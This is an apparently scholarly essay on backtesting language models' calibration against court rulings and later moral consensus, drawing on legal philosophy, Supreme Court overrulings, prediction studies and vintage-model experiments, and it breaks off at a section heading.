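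A court's ruling partly determines the right answer to a legal question, whereas agreement among geologists had no effect on whether South America moved away from Africa. If a country's highest court holds that a certain kind of contract is invalid, nobody can enforce such contracts from then on, even if the court misread the law. A tester who scores a model against rulings therefore has to decide whether to treat them as evidence of the correct reading of the law or only of what the court would decide.

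### Final rulings and right answers

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared a court to the official scorer in a game. The scorer's decisions are final, so the score stands even when the scorer misses a goal. But the game still has a scoring rule, and players who know it can correctly say that the scorer made a mistake. Hart contrasted this with an imaginary game of "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. In that game the scorer could never be wrong, and a player's opinion about the score could only be a guess at what the scorer would say. Hart thought courts were like the ordinary scorer, because their decisions can be final and still be wrong.

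Hart also thought that legal rules sometimes fail to settle a case. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains that, in his view, courts perform a "rule-producing function" at the margins of rules, though this does not let them decide anything they like.

The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *No right answer* that even hard cases may well have right answers, a view he called unpopular, and that questions without one may be much rarer than people suppose. In his example, a statute makes "sacrilegious" contracts invalid, two people sign a contract on a Sunday, and the community is divided over whether that counts as sacrilege. According to an obituary in Hearsay, his wider theory was that the law is whatever follows from the correct interpretation of the legal materials, aided by moral judgement, which means judges can get the law wrong.

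Suppose a model gives 70% to the contract being invalid, and the court enforces it. The Brier penalty is 0.49, but how to interpret it depends on the theory of law. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defined the law in 1897 as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On his view, the model made a forecast that failed. On Dworkin's view, the court may have been wrong, in which case the penalty comes from an incorrect label. On Hart's view, if the statute really left the matter open, the model was assigning a probability to a question that had no legal answer until the court chose one.

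Hart's view also makes a yes-or-no question misleading. Suppose the model assigns a 30% chance to the law having made the contract invalid, a 20% chance to the law having made it valid and a 50% chance to the law having left the matter open. The model should answer 30% when asked whether the law made the contract invalid, but a tester would probably read that as 70% for "valid". If the model's forecast is based on judges following the law where there is some and splitting evenly where there isn't, the chance it gives of a ruling against the contract is 55% (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5).

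All three men would grade answers to "Will the court enforce the contract?" the same way, which is a good reason to ask that question. But most people have a different question in mind when they ask a model about the law.

### Ruling, overruling and correctness

A tester can ask how a court will rule, whether a later court will overrule that decision, or what the law, correctly interpreted, requires. Early in 1896, a well-informed model might have given a 90% chance that the Supreme Court would uphold Louisiana's law on separate railway carriages for black and white passengers, a 10% chance that the Court would reverse itself within 60 years, and a 25% chance that the law was compatible with the Constitution's promise of equal protection. These answers are consistent, but a tester would have to grade them very differently, as three famous reversals show.

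| Dispute | First ruling | Later ruling | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial segregation | *Plessy* (1896): states may require it, 7–1 | *Brown* (1954): not in public schools, 9–0 | 58 |
| Gay sex | *Bowers* (1986): states may make it a crime, 5–4 | *Lawrence* (2003): they may not, 6–3 | 17 |
| Abortion | *Roe* (1973): the Constitution protects a right to it, 7–2 | *Dobbs* (2022): it does not, with five of nine justices voting to overrule *Roe* | 49 |

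*Plessy* is the easiest to grade for correctness, because nearly all lawyers now think the Court got it wrong. That consensus can serve as a proxy for the truth, much as scientific consensus does. But the date of the overruling is less clear than it looks, because *Plessy* was about trains. *Brown* was about schools, and the Court didn't extend its principle to city buses until 1956.

In *Bowers*, Justice Lewis Powell first sided with the man challenging the law, then changed his vote, which decided the case. In 1990 he said he had probably made a mistake. A forecast near 50% would have been about right, and the outcome is very weak evidence of the quality of the legal arguments. The majority in *Lawrence* wrote that *Bowers* was wrong when it was decided, so by the Court's own account it was final for 17 years but never correct, an example of Hart's distinction.

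*Roe* is harder to use as a test question. It stood for 49 years, and the Court reaffirmed its central holding in 1992. The *Dobbs* majority called it wrong from the start, and the dissenters disagreed. *Dobbs* settled whether the Court would overrule *Roe*, but American lawyers are still divided over what the Constitution required. A tester interested in legal correctness should probably leave *Roe* out.

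Overruling also depends heavily on who sits on the court. Three new justices joined between 2017 and 2020, and all three voted to overrule *Roe*. In 1973, a model would have had to foresee elections, a retirement and two deaths to forecast the overruling. Legal argument did offer some evidence that *Roe* was vulnerable. John Hart Ely, a scholar who favoured legal abortion, argued in 1973 that the decision had almost no basis in the Constitution, but many decisions survive severe criticism.

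The Court has decided more than 28,000 cases since 1816 and overruled only a few hundred of its precedents, or roughly 1%. A 1% chance of being overruled would therefore have been a reasonable estimate for each of these three precedents, but a model that gave it would get a very poor score of 0.98. A fair test would draw precedents at random, but a sample of 300 would include only about three that were overruled.

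No study appears to have tested whether language models can forecast overrulings. The closest work tests whether they can recognise past ones. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) found that models did worse on older cases, even though all the cases used explicit overruling language. If a modern model struggles to understand opinions from the 1890s, some of its error on *Plessy* would come from misreading the opinion rather than from poor judgement.

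### The scoring date

Suppose a model answers a constitutional question just before each of the three first rulings and assigns 80% probability to the position the Court then adopts. The tester phrases each question in the present tense, such as "Does the Constitution protect a right to abortion?", and grades the answers by the law on the day of scoring.

| Year of scoring | *Plessy* question | *Bowers* question | *Roe* question | Average Brier score |
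|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 2010 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| 2026 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The model's answers are the same in every row. In 2000 it looks slightly more accurate than a model that always assigns 50%, but by 2026 it looks very inaccurate.

Including a date in a question about a ruling keeps the answer from changing. "Will the Court recognise a right to abortion by the end of June 1973?" will always have the same answer. Questions about whether a ruling will be overruled also need a deadline, and the choice of deadline can change the answer. The Court overruled *Roe* after 49 years and five months, so the answer is "no" for a deadline of 49 years and "yes" for one of 50. A date doesn't help with questions about whether a ruling was legally correct, because the tester is relying on current opinion, which can change.

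Statutes go out of date in the same way. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on laws that legislatures had amended after the models' training cutoffs. Without access to the new text, the models mostly applied the old provisions with confidence and seldom declined to answer. ChatGPT-5.1 got the outcome right about 40% of the time, on questions where guessing would often get 50%, and its legal reasoning was right 0% of the time. A tester who graded only outcomes would have credited it for answers based on superseded law.

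### Predicting one term from the terms before it

Researchers were backtesting predictions of Supreme Court decisions before language models could make them. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) covered about 28,000 cases and 240,000 individual votes from 1816 to 2015. It used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each sorting cases by features such as the lower court involved or a justice's past voting. For each term, the model was trained only on earlier terms and then predicted whether the Court would reverse the decision under review.

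Katz and colleagues' model predicted 70.2% of cases and 71.9% of votes correctly. A rule that always guessed the more common outcome of the previous ten terms got 67.5% and 66.2%, so two centuries of data and about 1,500 feature columns improved accuracy on cases by less than three percentage points. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because Katz and colleagues chose the ten-term window with hindsight, as nearly the best one for predicting cases.

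The choice of baseline matters because the Court's reversal rate changes. For most of its history the Court usually upheld lower courts, but over the last 35 terms of the study it reversed in 63% of cases. A forecaster relying on the whole record would still have guessed "uphold". The random forest did worse against the baseline under Chief Justice John Roberts, who took office in 2005, when always guessing "reverse" became hard to beat.

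### Language models and unseen rulings

*The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) gives the most useful calibration figures. Stiglitz fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on cases from the 2010 through 2023 terms and tested it on 56 cases from the 2024 term. For each case, the model received information extracted from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument transcript, but no press commentary. It estimated the probability that each justice would vote to reverse, and a simulation turned those estimates into a probability for the case.

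| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| Katz and colleagues' method, rerun by Stiglitz | 68% | 75% |
| Human crowd on the site FantasySCOTUS | 81% | 76% |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |

The model led the crowd by about three cases, and the margin of error on 82% of 56 cases is roughly ten points either way. The crowd could also read commentary and wait until just before the decision to predict.

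On votes, the model's Brier score was 0.17. Stiglitz compares this with 0.35 for a forecaster who always predicts "reverse" with certainty, but few sensible people would do that. A forecaster who gave reversal a 65% chance on every vote would have scored 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.23. On cases, the model scored 0.16. The newsletter Legalytics puts the appealing side's historical win rate at 66% or more, and a forecaster who gave reversal a 66% chance in every case would have scored 0.20. The model's forecasts were informative, but much less so than the comparison with 0.35 suggests.

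Stiglitz also sorted the vote forecasts into ten groups by stated probability and compared each group's average with the actual outcomes. The weighted average gap, called the expected calibration error, was 0.058, or about six percentage points, which is fairly good. But the 501 votes came from only 56 cases, and justices in the same case respond to the same arguments. If the correlation within cases were 0.5, the votes would provide about as much information as 100 independent ones. The forecasts for whole cases had enough data for only three groups, and the gap was nine percentage points.

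Leakage seems limited but not impossible. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, before the test term began, but Stiglitz used other frontier models to extract the features from the court documents. If any of those models had learned the outcomes, hints could have reached the summaries. Legal tests can also leak answers through their own text, whatever the model saw in training. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) examines benchmarks built from court registries whose input text contains the label to be predicted, and notes that masking the label's name still leaves clues in the document's structure. Using briefs and arguments from before the decision, as Stiglitz did, avoids that problem.

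*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the 2025 term. All four models came out before the term opened, so the rulings can't have been in their original training text. Some predictions were surprisingly accurate, but much of the accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's usual ideological alignment. The models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds.

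### Does predicting judges involve judging arguments?

Stiglitz describes a contest to predict US Supreme Court decisions in the term that began in 2002, which provides some of the best evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require reading the legal arguments. Theodore Ruger and colleagues built a model that used six facts about each case, such as the lower court it came from and the type of party bringing the appeal, and did not use the briefs. The model predicted 75% of cases correctly, while the individual predictions of 83 law professors and appellate lawyers were right 59% of the time.

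Language models do read the briefs, but they may rely on the same sort of shortcut. In *Thompson v. United States*, the question was whether a law against false statements also covers statements that are misleading but true. Stiglitz's model predicted that Justices Alito and Thomas would uphold the conviction, but they voted to reverse. Stiglitz suggests that it relied on their general lack of sympathy for criminal defendants and underrated their attachment to the wording of statutes. If so, it failed in a case where a legal argument outweighed the justices' usual political leanings. It also correctly predicted only one of six unanimous decisions to uphold a lower court, apparently because it defaults to "reverse" when there is no strong signal.

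It did best on Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, predicting 86% of their votes correctly. Without the oral argument transcripts, its accuracy on both fell by more than ten percentage points. Questions from the bench are excellent clues to what a justice already thinks, so they help to forecast votes but not to determine which side is right. According to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings*, Sotomayor said that AI's ability to foresee rulings shows the justices are "way too predictable".

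Applying the law well can make a model worse at predicting judges' decisions. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy, while the judges were swayed by sympathy and not by precedent. Anyone who thinks precedent should decide such a case would say GPT-4o applied the law better, but its decisions would have been a poor forecast of the judges' rulings.

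*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked 40 models how they would vote in 1,749 Supreme Court cases. Most models agreed about equally often with justices appointed by Democratic and Republican presidents, partly because so many cases end in unanimous or nearly unanimous rulings. Most of the models therefore don't simply side with one party, though their votes may still be legally unsound.

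Good calibration on rulings is therefore useful to a client deciding whether to appeal, but it is weak evidence that a model can weigh legal arguments. A tester could get stronger evidence by running the model twice, once with only the justices' records and the basic facts of the case, and once with the briefs added. Any improvement in the Brier score would have to come from the briefs. Cases where the justices divide along unusual lines would be the most informative, because party loyalty predicts them badly. Even then, an improvement would show only that the model can tell which arguments persuade judges. Whether those are the better arguments remains open to dispute under Hart's account of the scorer and Dworkin's account of right answers.

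## Moral questions

A moral backtest would work much like a scientific one. The tester picks a practice or doctrine that people once defended openly but hardly anyone defends now, such as slavery, the divine right of kings or the legal inequality of women. A model limited to earlier text gives a probability that it is wrong, and the tester scores the answer against today's near-consensus.

Women's suffrage suits the existing vintage models best. The training text of TypewriterLM, the model in *A Language Model from 1913*, ends five years before Britain first let some women vote in parliamentary elections. If a model gives 70% to the claim that it is unjust to deny women the vote because of their sex, its Brier score is 0.09. Slavery is harder to test, because the training text of the main English vintage models all ends after the United States abolished it in 1865. The divine right of kings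 is harder still, because English writers argued over it in the 1680s and TypewriterLM's text begins in 1700.

The case for scoring a model this way rests on three premises:

1. The later moral agreement is better than the earlier one.
2. People reached it for reasons that were already available at the as-of date.
3. A model can reach it by weighing those reasons.

How plausible these are depends partly on what moral claims are. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, so slavery was wrong in 1700 even where everyone in power approved of it. Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on what people would agree to under suitable conditions, such as being well informed and unable to force terms on one another. Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths of either kind. Some think moral statements express attitudes, while relativists think a moral statement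 can be true only by the standards of a particular society.

### Is the later agreement better?

Realists can defend the first premise much as one defends scientific consensus. By 1900, people could read accounts by men and women who had escaped slavery, and could see societies functioning without slavery. Few writers still had an income that depended on defending it. But realists have nothing comparable to geologists' satellite measurements to check the result against. Even if there is a moral truth, opinion may not move towards it.

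Constructivists can point to who took part in the agreement. Enslaved people had no say in the laws of 1700, and women had almost none, so nobody could call those laws a fair agreement. Later agreements included far more of the people they affected. A tester can look up who was included, while realism provides nothing similar to check. But children, animals and people not yet born still have no vote, so a constructivist who thinks their interests count can't assume that a fair procedure would produce the current consensus.

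An anti-realist may say that "better" here only means "closer to us". A model that approved of slavery would have done well if tested by the standards of 1700. One can reply that even an anti-realist has reason to prefer some moral views to others, because some depend on false beliefs or apply a principle to one group but not another. Someone who wants a model to share their values, without the mistakes, could still find the test useful. But the score would then measure agreement with the tester's values, and a model's stated confidence of 70% would no longer be a probability of being right.

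The objection that every age would score its own moral views as correct also troubles moral realists. The Romans owned slaves and crucified people, yet they thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice. A Roman tester would have given full marks to a model that condemned human sacrifice and approved of slavery.

Values can even appear to improve when they are drifting at random. Suppose a society's position on some moral scale moves by a random step each century, with an average of zero and a variance of v. The expected squared distance between its position t centuries ago and its position today is

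expected squared distance = t × v

By this measure, the values of 300 years ago will on average be three times as far from today's as those of 100 years ago. Anyone looking back would see values moving closer to their own over time, whatever their own values were. The fact that older values look worse to us is therefore weak evidence of progress. Better evidence would be a change that corrected a mistake we can identify without assuming today's values.

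### Williams's argument

The Roman example comes from *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), in which the philosopher Evan Williams argues that modern Western societies are probably doing something terribly wrong without knowing it. Williams writes for fellow moral realists and acknowledges that a relativist would reject the argument's starting point.

Part of the argument is inductive. Nearly every past society had serious moral blind spots, and many of the people responsible sincerely thought they were doing right. If today's values are correct, Williams's generation would be the first to find them obvious. That seems unlikely, because the first generation to get everything right will most likely have had parents who got nearly everything right, and Williams's parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

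The other part is that a society might be mistaken about many issues, including animals, prisons, world poverty and its duties to future people. Suppose someone is 95% confident, on each of 15 independent issues, that current practice is not a moral catastrophe. The chance that all 15 judgements are correct is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so at least one catastrophe is more likely than not.

The figure depends on the issues being independent. If the 15 possible mistakes could only occur together, perhaps because they all came from one bias, the chance of any catastrophe would be 5%, and if no two could occur together, it would be 75%. Williams notes that some exclude each other, since a country can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. Williams also thinks that 15 issues and a 5% risk for each are conservative figures. The conclusion seems plausible even if nobody can put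 a reliable number on it.

Williams takes it for granted that slavery was wrong, and the argument does little to undermine that answer. Williams warns about mistakes in practices that people still defend or have not thought to question. A test of settled questions leaves these out because it can include only the moral mistakes that people eventually noticed, so a model might do well on all of them and still share every current blind spot.

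The test could also penalise a model for holding a correct moral view that its scorers don't yet accept. Suppose a model limited to text from 1913 gives 60% to the claim that killing animals for food is a serious wrong. If the tester treats today's majority opinion as the settled answer, the model's Brier score is 0.36, worse than the 0.25 it would get for declining to judge by answering 50%. Tolerance of a practice is poor evidence that people have settled the question. It would be safer to use only cases where a society openly argued about a practice, changed its mind and has since stopped arguing.

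### Were the reasons available?

Many of the arguments that eventually won are very old. In 1688 settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested against slavery by appealing to the Golden Rule. In 1689 John Locke attacked the theory that kings inherited their authority from Adam, partly by pointing out that nobody could identify Adam's heir. A moral realist can cite such cases as evidence that careful people could see the answer early.

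If the reasons for treating women as equals were already clear, it is odd that so many intelligent people missed them. Perhaps some moral knowledge needs experience, such as living among women who vote and practise medicine. A model trained only on text written before people had that experience would lack evidence, much as a reader in 1930 lacked the ocean-floor surveys that later supported continental drift.

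Constructivists can look for the reasons in principles that people already accepted. Americans who declared that all men are created equal while owning slaves had a contradiction to resolve, and they needed no new evidence to see it. But consistency alone doesn't determine which belief to give up. In the decades before the Civil War, some defenders of slavery resolved the contradiction by rejecting the claim that all men are created equal.

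Anti-realists may doubt that reasons did much to change moral opinion. War and economic change also altered it, and historians still argue over how much each contributed to British abolition. If opinion changed mainly because of events, a model that weighed the available arguments well might reasonably have stayed near 50%, and the tester would wrongly mark it down. But an event can speed up the acceptance of an argument without being the only reason to accept it. British women probably got the vote sooner because of the First World War, but the case for it had been in print for decades.

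### False claims about facts

The best support for the second premise comes from disputes in which one side relied on factual mistakes. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman says that past moral disputes regularly involved false factual claims. The divine right of kings, for example, included the factual claim that God had given monarchs a mandate, and monarchs paid some of the scholars who defended it.

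Shulman's other example is women's entry to the professions. Opponents argued that admitting women would be bad because women didn't want to enter. This makes no sense, since a ban would then be pointless. John Stuart Mill had raised nearly the same objection in 1869, so a model limited to text from 1913 could have found it. Opponents also predicted that society would suffer if women gained new rights. One can check such predictions without assuming that today's values are correct.

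A tester can divide a moral question into parts. For example, the 1913 question of whether England should let women become solicitors includes forecasts about what would happen if it did. Those forecasts can now be graded, because Parliament opened the legal profession to women in 1919.

| Claim for the model to judge | What settles it |
|---|---|
| If the law allows it, at least 50 women will qualify as solicitors within 20 years | Professional registers |
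| Women who sit the same examinations will pass about as often as men | Examination records |
| Legal study will damage women's health | Medical records |
| If women can do the work as well as men, it is unjust to keep them out | Only later moral agreement |

The test can score the first three claims in the ordinary way. The last needs moral consensus as a proxy ground truth, with all the doubts about whether that consensus is better or merely later. A single question about whether the ban is unjust mixes the two kinds of claim, so its score can hide where a model went wrong. If F is the claim that women would do the work about as well as men, then

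P(unjust) = P(F) × P(unjust if F) + P(not F) × P(unjust if not F)

Two models can arrive at the same total from very different beliefs.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Women would do the work about as well as men | 90% | 50% |
| The ban is unjust, if they would | 60% | 95% |
| The ban is unjust, if they would not | 10% | 15% |
| The ban is unjust, overall | 55% | 55% |

Both models get a Brier score of about 0.20 on the overall question. On the factual claim that women would do the work as well as men, Model A scores 0.01 and Model B 0.25. On whether the ban is unjust if that claim is true, Model A scores 0.16 and Model B 0.0025. Model A's error comes mainly from low confidence in the moral principle and Model B's from low confidence in the facts, so more evidence about women's work would help Model B but do little for Model A.

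Factual and moral questions are seldom this easy to separate. Whether somebody does a job "well" is partly a value judgement, and in 1913 the evidence about women's abilities came from a society that had denied most of them the relevant education. Someone could also accept every factual claim in the table and still think women had a duty to stay at home.

A fair set of factual questions should include some claims that the losing side got right and some that the winning side got wrong. Jamaican planters predicted that sugar production would fall once slavery ended, and it fell sharply. Some suffrage campaigners wrongly predicted that women voters would end war. If the set includes only the false claims of people who defended injustice, a model could score well by always marking reformers' claims as true. The Jamaican case also shows that the answer to a moral question doesn't simply follow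 from the facts, because hardly anyone thinks the fall in sugar production justified slavery.

### Can a model weigh the reasons?

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that the probabilities a language model assigns to words implicitly depend on the values of the people who wrote its training text. A vintage model might therefore approve of slavery because those people did, or condemn it because abolitionists wrote a great deal. Either way, it would not have weighed any arguments.

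*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918, which repeat the prejudices of the time. When prompted with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a model with 107 million parameters produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper. A model with 349 million parameters wrote what looked like a population study. It put the number of foreign Jews at 700,000 and, three lines away, gave a figure of 82,000 for the whole province. The larger model had learned to present prejudice as fact, with invented numbers, which is the kind of bundling Shulman describes. This is a single example from a prompt that named the topic. Given a neutral news opening, the larger model wrote an ordinary birth notice.

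The builders argue that suppressing such output would make the models less useful for historical research. Liu similarly warns that Lüshi-1840 repeats its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank. A moral backtest starts with a model that faithfully imitates its period and tests whether it can reason its way beyond the views of that period.

A moral realist can be fairly hopeful. Texts from 1700 say plainly that cruelty is wrong and that people should treat others as they wish to be treated, and a capable model could apply those principles to slavery. Shulman's rule of imagining a case with the sides reversed might help. But the texts also contain long arguments for exceptions, and a model has to recognise these as bad without being told.

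Constructivists would have the model work out what terms everyone affected could accept. That is a well-defined task for a strong model, but in the case of slavery it requires knowing what enslaved people would say, and the model has little of their writing to learn from.

On an anti-realist view, reasoning can remove false beliefs and inconsistencies, but its conclusions still depend on the attitudes it starts from. According to *Williams on Ethics Knowledge and Reflection*, Bernard Williams (not Evan Williams) had a related doubt, because he thought that no amount of argument could bring a person to care about the welfare of others. If that is right, two models could reason equally well from different authors' attitudes and still disagree about slavery. The usual reply is that hardly anyone starts with no concern for others. Many people who defended slavery cared about their families and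 neighbours, and one could argue that they should extend that concern to enslaved people.

Fine-tuning with a modern AI as judge is probably riskier for moral questions than for scientific ones. The judge would likely mark down a reply that defended white supremacy, even if the tester asked it to judge only how well the model followed instructions. This is another reason to use a vintage model without chat training.

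### Whose text survives

The people harmed by a practice usually left the least writing about it. Several American slave states, for example, made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. *Chronologic* warns that the written record is a biased sample of the past, and that training a model on it may flatten the remaining differences between writers.

TypewriterLM's training data includes records of the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, which preserve the speech of some ordinary people. These records supply only 39 million of its 54 billion tokens, while parliamentary debates supply 193 million. The builders also used debates from 1853 to 1864, when Parliament had no women members, to teach the model to hold a conversation, and they copied its side word for word from the speeches.

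The bias can reverse the apparent balance of opinion. Suppose half of a population suffers under a practice and all of them oppose it, while 80% of the other half support it and the rest oppose it. Overall support is 40%. If the people who suffer wrote only 2% of the surviving text about the practice, and supporters wrote 80% of the rest, about 78% of the text supports it (0.98 × 0.8). A model that learned opinion from this text would wrongly classify the practice as popular. A tester who used the same text to decide whether the question was contested might drop it from the test, although most people at the time opposed the practice.

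The missing writing matters to a moral realist as evidence of how much harm the practice did, and to a constructivist because it would have recorded the views of people whose agreement was necessary. A tester could partly make up for its absence by adding testimony to the prompt, such as the account of slavery that Olaudah Equiano published in 1789. Comparing the model's answers with and without the testimony would show whether it changes them. But the tester would choose the documents with hindsight, so the prompt should also include the best defences of the practice from the same years.

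### What past writers approved of

Researchers have run several experiments on changing moral opinion, but these mostly measure something other than moral judgement. Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, tracked the moral associations of words in English books from 1800 to 1999. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. For each decade, they measured how far a word such as "slavery" lay from the average position of words for virtues and the average position of words for vices. The probability they gave to each class was

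p(class) ∝ e^(−distance to the class average)

If a word lies 1.0 from the virtue average and 1.5 from the vice average, the formula gives virtue 62%. When tested on each known moral word from the 1990s in turn, the method correctly classified 90% of them as virtue or vice. Its ratings for about 12,000 words correlated moderately (0.43) with how pleasant people found those words, although a word like "dessert" can be pleasant without being moral.

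"Slavery" began near the border between virtue and vice and moved steadily towards vice, with a drop around the 1860s. "Democracy" moved the other way. These curves could help a tester choose an as-of date from before writers changed their minds. But the method records what writers associated with a word, including their prejudices, so the 62% in the example is not the chance that anything is right. For instance, the method listed "jew" among the ten words that moved fastest towards moral relevance, and matched it with the category "degradation".

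Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, came closer to a moral backtest, although they were testing whether talking to talkie-1930 changed people's beliefs about the past. They had talkie-1930 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complete 12 sentences about practices such as contraception, the death penalty and paid work by married women. The two models gave opposing completions for ten of the 12.

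The sentences came from a pool of about 420 survey questions, minus those that asked about facts. For example, a question about whether smoking causes lung cancer was left out because changes in the answers would reflect medical research, not morality. Talkie still made factual claims when giving its reasons. It called interracial marriage "unsuccessful" because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". A tester could check that claim against divorce records and score it separately from the moral verdict.

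Eight of the sentences came from old Gallup polls, and talkie's answer was on the same side as the earliest poll for five of them. Random guessing would match at least five about 36% of the time, so this is weak evidence that talkie represents the opinions of its period. The polls also date from 1936 or later, after talkie's text ends. Yakura and colleagues warn against treating the model as a person from 1930, because the surviving record overrepresents literate and well-connected people.

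Each model was sampled 25 times per sentence to find its usual verdict. One could turn those samples into a confidence score, so that 20 unfavourable verdicts out of 25 would count as 80%. But for a vintage model, the 80% might only reflect how often the writers in its training data disapproved. Several of the topics, including abortion and the death penalty, also remain unsettled.

### What people will approve of next

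Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym* to test whether models can anticipate moral change. They wanted to keep AI systems from entrenching the values of their own time. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to train a smaller and a larger model for each of nine centuries. They then used a 5,104-item questionnaire to measure each model's values on 19 dimensions, such as loyalty and avoiding deception.

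ProgressGym sets three tasks. In PG-Follow, an algorithm has to keep a model's values close to those of each successive century's model. In PG-Predict, it receives the preferences of past centuries and has to bring the model close to those of later centuries. In PG-Coevolve, influence runs both ways, so the AI's answers also change the simulated humans. Each task's score depends on how similar two sets of values are.

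One kind of algorithm only adapts to the latest century, while another extends the trend across centuries. If an answer scores −1 (rejected) under one century's model and +1 (preferred) under the next, a straight line through the two gives +3 for the century after, a stronger preference for it. With one training method, the best trend-following algorithm scored 29.5 on PG-Predict and the best one that only adapted scored 23.3. With the other training method, the best algorithm that only adapted was slightly ahead, at 31.7 against 31.3. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

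All of these algorithms can do well without weighing moral arguments. Extrapolating a trend works equally well whether opinion is moving towards justice or away from it. Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but their measure of progress rises with resemblance to later centuries, so random drift would count as progress too.

The century models also represent people of the past poorly. Qiu and colleagues built them by training Llama 3, a modern model, on older text, so even the 13th-century model began with modern knowledge and values. On some dimensions, the models for different centuries gave very similar answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality may have been stable, but leftover modern values could produce the same pattern. They acknowledge that the models have limited ability to reflect historical trends. Later work, including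 *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), has continued to study the danger that AI systems will keep opinions from changing.

*Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) sets out a cleaner test of forecasting. It uses the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their attitudes since 1972. A model sees past results and has to predict a later one. In one prompt, the share of people who say same-sex relations are "not wrong at all" rises from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021, and the model has to predict the figure for 2024.

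Ghenis compares the models with simple statistical rules. Repeating the last result gives 62%, and a straight line through the six figures in the prompt gives about 61%. A model that predicted a similar figure would have shown little understanding of why opinion changes. Reversals would be a better test of that understanding, and Ghenis notes that support for LGBTQ rights has recently fallen on several measures after years of growth.

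Ghenis checks calibration by having each model give a range that should contain the true figure 90% of the time, then counting how often it does. With 16 independent forecasts, a calibrated model's ranges would contain 12 or fewer of the true figures about 7% of the time, so a single survey year can reveal only severe overconfidence. Attitudes also tend to move together, so there are fewer than 16 independent results.

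Leakage is a smaller problem than in most historical tests, since GPT-4o's training ended in October 2023, before the 2024 answers were collected. But the prompt describes GPT-4o as a social scientist in 2021, and the model may have learned about other polls from 2022 and 2023. The survey also changed from face-to-face interviews to mostly online forms. People may be more candid online, so the published figures could change even if people's moral views stayed the same.

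Forecasting values doesn't seem to be a way to quantify uncertainty about which moral framework is correct, though Ghenis suggests it could be. Someone who thinks same-sex relations are wrong and someone who thinks they are fine can both predict 62%, and neither has to change their moral view if the forecast comes true. Similarly, whether smoking causes cancer is a different question from whether experts will soon agree that it does.

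To measure the gap, a tester could ask a vintage model, in separate conversations, whether it is unjust to deny women the vote and whether most people in 50 years will think so. If the answers are always nearly the same, the model may be treating moral questions as forecasts. If they differ, the tester can see which one better matches the later consensus, though a match would not show why the model gave that answer.

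### Scoring without a consensus

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) argue in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* that reliable moral labels are hard to build because people use several moral frameworks and have many biases. They looked for moral answers inside models without human labels, using an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for a set of answers that fit together well according to the model.

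The resulting answers beat those of ordinary base models and chatbots on two collections of moral judgements. Models trained on these answers also did at least as well as models trained on human labels. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models already have some capacity for moral reasoning, which the algorithm brings out.

The result is encouraging for the third premise, but the two collections contain present-day people's judgements, and the models learned from present-day text, so the algorithm may only have recovered the values that both share. A vintage model would be a harder test, because the most coherent answers in its training text might not be the ones people accept today. If making its answers more coherent moved them towards supporting equality for women, that would be some evidence that the reasons for equality were already available in 1913. The answers might instead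 move the other way, since many opponents of equality also had a consistent view of the world.

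## Whether calibration on settled questions carries over to open ones

Suppose a model has passed a fair backtest with no leakage, and 70% of the claims it rated 70% likely turned out to be true. It then gives the same rating to a claim that nutrition scientists still dispute. Anyone who trusts that rating assumes that the model's 70% is as reliable on open questions as on settled ones.

In symbols, as in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), calibration means that

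Pr(right | confidence = p) = p

at every confidence level p the model uses. The vertical bar means "given". A backtest can check this only for settled questions, so applying the result to open ones takes a further assumption:

Pr(right | confidence = p, open) = Pr(right | confidence = p, settled)

The transfer assumption is that a model's calibration on settled questions carries over to open ones. It has to hold at each confidence level that people want to rely on. Open questions can be harder, and a model might get 80% of settled questions right but only 60% of open ones. The assumption still holds if the model's confidence falls to match. It fails when open questions differ from settled ones in a way that affects the model's accuracy but not its confidence.

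### When the assumption holds

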